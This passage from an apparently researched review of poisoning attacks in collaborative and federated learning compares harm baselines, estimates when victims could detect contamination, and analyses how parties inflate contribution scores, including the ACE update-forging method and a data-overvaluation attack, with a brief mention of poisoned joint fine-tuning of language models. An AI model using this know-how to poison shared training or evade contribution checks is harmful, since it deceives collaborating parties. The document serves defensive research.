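
- With the local model: acc(*V* + *A′*) − acc(*Vᵢ*) is what the victim gains by joining.
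- With the coalition baseline: acc(*V* + *A′*) − acc(*V*) is what the attacker's participation adds or takes away.
- With the honest joint model: acc(*V* + *A*) − acc(*V* + *A′*) is what the attack costs.

Suppose a hospital's local model is 75% accurate, the hospital and the other victims could reach 86% without the attacker, and the whole group could reach 90% if the attacker were honest. An attacked joint model would pass the release rule at either 88% or 84% accuracy. At 88%, the hospital gains 13 points by joining and loses 2 to the attack, but the attacker's data still add 2 points. At 84%, the hospital still gains 9 points by joining, but it would do better if the group expelled the attacker.

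The table shows which baselines the main studies used.

| Case | Local model | Coalition without the attacker | Honest joint model | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination attack | Yes | No | Yes | Contamination accuracy |
| Subpopulation attack | No | In effect | No | Target and collateral damage |
| SelfishAttack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accuracy gap |
| Game between competitors | Yes | No | Yes | Squared error |
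| Joint fine-tuning | In a chart only | No | Yes | Safety scores |

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* compares the attacked model with one trained without the false records. If the attacker supplies only false records, the comparison model is the coalition baseline, trained on the other participants' data alone. If the attacker also supplies genuine records, the comparison model is trained on them too, and its accuracy is probably between that of the coalition baseline and that of the honest joint model.

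Only Jia and colleagues report all three baselines. Their coalition always used the mean, so comparing it with parties that used the median or the trimmed mean also measures the effect of changing the aggregation rule. On the tweets, the coalition was slightly more accurate than an honest joint model that used the trimmed mean, despite having less data.

### Who can compute each baseline

A party can train its local model without anyone's help, and that model is a sufficient baseline for a bank deciding whether to join. On a pooled server, training all the local models uses each record once, as training the joint model does, so the release rule roughly doubles the training computation.

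A group deciding whether to admit or expel a party needs the coalition baseline. If ten equal parties don't know whom to suspect, they have to train ten models, each on nine parties' data, which takes about nine times as much computation as the joint model. Checking every possible pair of colluders would take another 45 models and 36 times the computation of the joint model. A server that holds the pooled data could train all these models without further help from the parties, but in federated learning the remaining parties would have to repeat the whole training for each one. The error-rate rejection that Raynal and Troncoso tested takes less computation, but it covers only one round at a time.

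A victim seeking compensation would need the honest joint model, but it can't train one because only the attacker knows what its own honest records would have been. Researchers can train one because they play the attacker themselves. The victims could estimate the honest model's accuracy by training on data from three, five and seven parties and extrapolating to ten. This would work only if the parties had similar data, and some of the smaller groups might include the attacker.

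### What each measure of harm misses

| Measure | What it counts | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Right answers on all records | Backdoors and errors in a small group |
| Contamination accuracy | Records with the chosen attribute that get the chosen label | Any other kind of error |
| Target damage | Extra errors in one group | Damage to a group that nobody tested |
| Collateral damage | Extra errors outside that group | The attack on the group itself |
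| Accuracy gap | The attackers' accuracy minus the victims' | Attacks that spoil every copy equally |
| Squared error | Squared distance from the true value | A small shift in one of many values |
| Safety score | Safe answers to harmful requests | Other harm, such as less helpful answers |

Two measures of damage to the same group can give different figures. In Hayes and Ohrimenko's credit card experiment, contamination accuracy rose from 11% to 23% because the model flagged more single men as likely defaulters. If the attack cleared nobody and all the newly flagged men would have repaid, target damage is 12 points. If a quarter of them would have defaulted, the model is newly wrong about 9% of the group and newly right about 3%, so target damage is 6 points.

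Target damage could serve as a common measure for many attacks. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* defines the target of a backdoor as ordinary data with the mark added, and the target of a general attack as all the data, so a general attack can't cause collateral damage outside its target. A researcher who designed the attack knows which target to test, but a victim usually doesn't.

The accuracy gap between attackers and victims can be small even when the damage is severe. When Jia and colleagues had attackers send random noise to parties that averaged their updates, everyone's CIFAR-10 model became no better than guessing, but the gap was only 0.8 points. The gap is a suitable measure for a study of rivalry, but the study also has to report the victims' own accuracy alongside it.

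With squared error, the result depends on which true value the error is measured against. Dorner and colleagues measure every party's error against the mean for all parties' customers. Suppose that sampling noise contributes 0.2 to a bank's local error, and the difference between its customers and everyone else's contributes 0.8. The bank's local error is then 1, and a joint estimate from ten such banks, all honest, has an error of 0.1. But if the bank only wants the figure for its own customers, its local error is 0.2 and the joint estimate's is 0.74, so it would do better alone even if nobody attacked.

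The attack success rates in *SafeNet* include errors that a model trained without poisoned data would also make. These errors inflate the rates for hard images but hardly affect those for backdoors, because such a model would rarely assign the attacker's label to marked images.

A defence can improve one safety score while worsening another. Ye and colleagues also scored answers with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate them. In one of their settings, the aggregation rule DnC, which tries to remove malicious updates, improved the Rule score and the reward model's score but lowered the MD-Judge score.

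### Could a victim notice?

A victim could look for contamination by checking the joint model's predictions for each group in the victim's validation data. Suppose a bank has 1,000 validation records, 30 of which describe single men. At the rates in the credit card experiment, an uncontaminated joint model would flag about 3 of the 30 as likely defaulters, and the contaminated model about 7.

The number that an honest model flags varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.11 × 0.89), or about 1.7. Seven is roughly two standard deviations above the expected 3.3, and an honest model would flag seven or more about 4% of the time. Seven or more flags would give a bank that already suspected this particular link weak evidence for it, but the contaminated model would flag that many only 55% of the time.

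A bank that doesn't know what to look for has to test every pair of attribute and label. Among 100 pairs like this one, an uncontaminated model would produce about four results at least as suspicious. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the bank would have to ignore any result below 11 flagged men out of 30, and the contaminated model would reach that number only about 6% of the time. Testing combinations such as "single and male" makes detection even harder, because 50 attributes can form more than 1,200 pairs of attributes.

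A bank could catch this attack four times out of five, with the same protection against false alarms, if its validation data included about 130 single men, which would take roughly 4,400 records in all. Nine victims with 1,000 records each could also combine their results. Together they have 270 single men, of whom an honest model would flag about 30 and the contaminated model about 62, a difference of more than six standard deviations. They would need to share only two counts for each pair of attribute and label: how many records have the attribute, and how many of those received the label. The attacker could report false counts, but it would supply only one report in ten.

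All these calculations assume that the victims know the honest rate of 11%, which they could learn only from an honest joint model. A bank can instead compare the joint model with its own local model by running both on the same 30 men. If the models disagree on four men, the probability that the joint model flags all four and the local model clears them is 1 in 16, assuming that disagreements in either direction are equally likely. But an honest joint model might also differ from a weak local one in this way because it has learned more.

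### Scoring each party's contribution

Some systems score every party's contribution instead of looking for an attack, and use the scores to divide revenue or choose whose data to use next. Let *N* be the set of all *n* parties and *v*(*S*) the value, usually the test accuracy, of a model trained on the data of the parties in *S*. The leave-one-out score of party *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

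For a single attacker, this method is the same as the comparison with the coalition baseline. However, *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) points out that it overlooks interactions between parties. If two hospitals hold equivalent scans, removing either hospital changes nothing, so both score zero even if the scans are essential.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, takes such overlaps into account. It is the average amount by which party *i* raises the value when it joins, over every order in which the parties could arrive:

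*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* of other parties, including the empty one. The two hospitals would now share the credit for their scans equally.

The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions about a participant whose data are partly harmful. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, and there are two equal victims and one attacker.

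| The attacker joins | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Second | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| Third | 80% | 78% | −2 |

The attacker's leave-one-out score is −2, because the victims would do better without it. Its Shapley value is +4, the average of the three changes. If the parties shared revenue by Shapley value, the attacker would receive a seventh. The Shapley value is higher because it also counts the attacker's effect on small groups of parties, which gain from almost any extra data. Like the release rule, it rewards a party for improving on weak models. Neither score would reveal an attack on a small subgroup if *v* is overall accuracy.

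Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs a model for every possible group, which means 1,023 models for ten parties and more than a million for twenty. Leave-one-out needs 11 and 21. Most systems for federated learning avoid retraining by reusing the updates. In *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, the leave-one-out score compares the joint model with the same model minus one party's update. According to *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026), randomness in training and in such approximations makes the scores uncertain, and parties can raise their Shapley-based pay by splitting their data. A party can also gain by registering copies of its data. If two hospitals with equivalent scans receive 10 points each and one of them registers again with the same scans, the three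 participants receive 6.7 points each, and that hospital collects 13.3.

Parties can also inflate their scores by falsifying their updates, as Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, showed. Their attacker doesn't train at all. It predicts how the joint model will change next and sends the prediction as its own update. If *wₜ* is the joint model in round *t* and *gₜ₋₁* the last joint update, the prediction is

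*gₜ₋₁* + *Hₜ*(*wₜ* − *wₜ₋₁*),

where *Hₜ* describes how the update changes as the model changes. The attacker estimates this term from the last few joint models. If the correction looks too large to be reliable, it sends the previous joint update with a little noise instead. On CIFAR-10, a prediction took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for honest training.

The attack works because many scoring methods reward updates that resemble the joint update or perform well on the server's validation data. Xu and colleagues tested the attack on five methods, including leave-one-out and a Shapley approximation, mostly with ten parties. The attacker was the party that would have scored lowest if it had been honest. In one test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the attacker rose from last place to second. In another, on CIFAR-10, its share of the total score rose from 4.5%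 to 19.6%. Five existing defences were worse at identifying the attacker than picking parties at random.

The attack hardly worsened the victims' models. Compared with honest training, the joint model's accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +3.8 points. The paper puts the largest deviation at 1%, but its own table doesn't support that figure. Accuracy often rose because the prediction, which reflected everyone's data, replaced an update trained on the attacker's poor data. The harm is in how the revenue is divided, so comparing accuracies wouldn't reveal it, whatever the baseline.

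Retraining without the suspect would probably expose this attacker, because leaving it out would change little. But retraining gives the parties another chance to cheat if they supply their data again for each model. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a party that uses better data in the runs that count in its favour and worse data in those that count against it. This raised its Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out score by four orders of magnitude. The leave-one-out increase is probably so large partly because honest scores are often close to zero.

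The attack on leave-one-out works only if the server scores parts of a party's data separately. If the server leaves out the whole party, that party can't influence the model trained without it. Shapley values remain vulnerable because they also depend on smaller groups that include the attacker. A pooled server that accepts each party's records only once would prevent both versions of the attack. Zheng and colleagues instead propose a different score, Truth-Shapley, under which honest reporting is a party's best strategy.

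### What a study should report

A study of an attacker who still helps its victims should report accuracy for the local models, the coalition model, the attacked joint model and the honest joint model. All of them should be tested on the same records, and the last three, which are all jointly trained, should use the same aggregation rule. This often requires little extra work. Hayes and Ohrimenko could have added the coalition baseline by training on the nine honest parties' records, which would have taken about 90% of the computation needed for one more joint model. Ye and colleagues would only have had to report their local models' helpfulness scores.

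Each victim decides separately whether to use the joint model, so it would be more useful to report how many victims would accept it when they test it on their own records than to report only an average over the victims. It would also help to report how much the results vary between training runs.

A study should report the harm to the attacker's target alongside the harm to everything else, for both the attacked and the honest joint model. Absolute figures are better than ratios. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), for example, divides the attackers' total contribution score with manipulation by their total without it, which can give a huge ratio when the honest score is close to zero. If the attacker is a competitor, the study should also give the accuracy of the model it keeps for itself.

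Readers also need to know what share of the parties and of the records the attacker controls, how many of its records are false, and how many validation records belong to the targeted group.
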